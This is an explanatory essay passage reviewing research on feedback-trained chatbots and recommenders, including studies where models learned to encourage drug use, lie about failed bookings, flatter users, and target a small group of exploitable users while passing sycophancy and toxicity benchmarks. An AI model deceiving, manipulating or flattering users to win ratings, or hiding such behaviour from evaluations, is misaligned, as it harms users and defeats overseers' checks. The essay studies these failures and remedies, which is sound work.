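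*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and behaved well in most of the tests at the start. Each round of training used the top sixteenth of conversations by average rating as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. Every reply got the same label as its whole conversation, so in a two-turn conversation the second rating also affected the first reply's label.

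| Setting | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 1 | To encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted encouragement |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |
| Booking tickets | 2 | To say that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky activity | 2 | To leave out the dangers, so that the user was more likely to try it |

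The advice setting comes closest to the business plan. A simulated user who tried smoking, for example, had a good time and could then rate later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. In the two single-turn settings, the model still learned to do harm, even though it had no later rating to plan for.

The study also included conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and the resulting models were not significantly more harmful than those trained on one or two steps. This result may reflect the training method more than the effect of long horizons, but the study provides little evidence that planning further ahead made the models more harmful.

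It does show that such behaviour can be hard to detect. When only 2 per cent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background notes and gave everyone else proper advice. Its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. A chatbot that learns from paid raters has less opportunity to single out users this way, because it usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it.

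When another language model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to discourage users from booking at all. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data.

### Selection can bring the incentive back

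Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that setting γ to zero doesn't always remove the incentive to sacrifice a rating now for better ratings later, though in principle it should. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their name for a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. Such a change can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes collisions rarer, but it is a problem if a recommender becomes more accurate by making its users easier to predict.

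The test was a game in which an agent repeatedly cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so an agent should cooperate if γ is above 0.5 and defect if γ is zero. No person takes part, but cooperating, like blaming the critics, brings a loss now and a larger gain one step later.

Agents that learned by a standard method at γ = 0 almost always defected. *Population-based training* runs many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. When it was added to the standard method, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each one was still learning at γ = 0.

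An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. An agent's own learning accounts only for the reward it immediately loses by cooperating. But the outer process compares the agents' rewards at the end of each interval, and these include the benefits of earlier cooperation, so it copies the cooperators. This can happen even when it selects after every step, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too.

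A myopic learner can make a similar mistake without any selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning at γ = 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, which gave a reward of 0, with defecting after defecting, which gave −0.5. In effect, it attributed the benefit of the previous action to the current one.

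Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Users grew more interested in whatever topic it showed them, and those who disliked its choices used it less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests changed faster and further, and some kinds of user left more quickly. Part of this came from the faster learning, since at equal accuracy, population-based training increased the changes only above 60 per cent accuracy.

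The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its sacrifice. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the game, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. A designer therefore can't assume that a system is myopic just because γ is zero, since the process that decides which systems to keep also matters.

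### What one reply can exploit

A system can also change people without gaining anything from the change. A recommender with a horizon of one step will show a misleading headline if it gets more clicks than honest news. Readers then lose trust in the recommendations, but this loss comes too late to affect the choice. A longer horizon would help here. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, but warn that a longer horizon might also let a recommender find ways to addict people. They conclude that no horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

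The best-known example in chatbots is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Wang and colleagues group it with wordiness as a way of exploiting surface features that raters tend to like, and they treat manipulation of the evaluator as a separate category. A chatbot can flatter users without planning ahead if they reward the flattery immediately.

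On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

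Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the withdrawal. The company released it anyway after good results in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions. These tests were an outer selection process, like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. There is no sign that they favoured a model that changed its users over time. But a test that ran for months could favour such a model, even if the company had trained every version on single replies.

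OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. This makes sense if users eventually tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But long-term satisfaction would also rise if users came to depend on the flattery, as in the business plan example. The company would need evidence besides satisfaction to tell whether it had risen for this reason.

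Sycophancy appears in many models, not only after one faulty update. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a comparison in which 11 models protected users' self-image an average of 45 percentage points more than people did. In 48 per cent of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. In a separate test of 17 models, alignment training made them give in more under repeated pressure, while larger size and training in reasoning made them more resistant.

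Raters are one likely cause of sycophancy. In a set of human comparisons that Anthropic collected, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies the kind of rater bias that makes a learned reward favour agreement over correctness. It proposes keeping the model as close as possible to what the usual training would produce, without letting it become more sycophantic than it was before training. But human feedback may not be the only cause, since researchers disagree about whether models are sycophantic before they receive any.

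Longer interactions can make the problem worse even if the model doesn't plan. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single replies with set-ups in which a model reconsiders and refines its work over several turns. The extra turns increased sycophancy, and the increase was sometimes larger in more capable models. The pressure to agree accumulated during use, so training on single replies doesn't guarantee good behaviour in long conversations.

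Such measurements can overstate the problem. In many tests, a user objects to the model's answer, and any change of answer counts as sycophancy. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a model may also change its answer because it was uncertain to begin with. In that case, the change could be reasonable.

### Rating after the consequences

When a chatbot tells a shopper good news about a television, the shopper can't yet know whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and that the chatbot can raise these expectations by lying. They propose simulating what happens after the user decides what to buy and showing the rater the outcome, so that the rater judges the conversation with *hindsight*. The rating can then reflect later consequences without the agent having to look further ahead.

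The researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, and used a larger language model as both simulator and rater. When the ratings were immediate, satisfaction rose during training while users' results got worse. One shopping chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

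They then tested two shopping chatbots with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. Buyers rated the chatbot, learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose to keep or return their purchase. The researchers scored an unsuitable purchase as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

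| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, so a company that collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, these ratings also did not correlate significantly with how much users benefited.

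The argument against judging a chatbot in hindsight is that the chatbot may change what people want as well as what they believe. If Bob gives his verdict only at the end, the system does best by converting him, even when its horizon is one step, because the converted Bob will approve. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call judging by final preferences "carte blanche" for influence. Likewise, the user with the business plan might later find the remark about jealous critics wise.

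Judging by outcomes can also reward longer schemes, as Farquhar and colleagues found when they calculated approval from outcomes. Liang and colleagues' raters judge by outcomes too, but the simulator limits what a chatbot can gain by deception. If the simulator works out the facts, such as a television's resolution, without seeing the conversation, the chatbot's reply can't change them. The reply can still influence what the user buys, and a longer simulation would include more choices to influence.

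Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that unfold over many stages. Shopping suits their method because the requirement stays fixed and the buyer soon learns whether the product meets it. Career advice may take years to judge, and by then it may have changed what the person wants from work.
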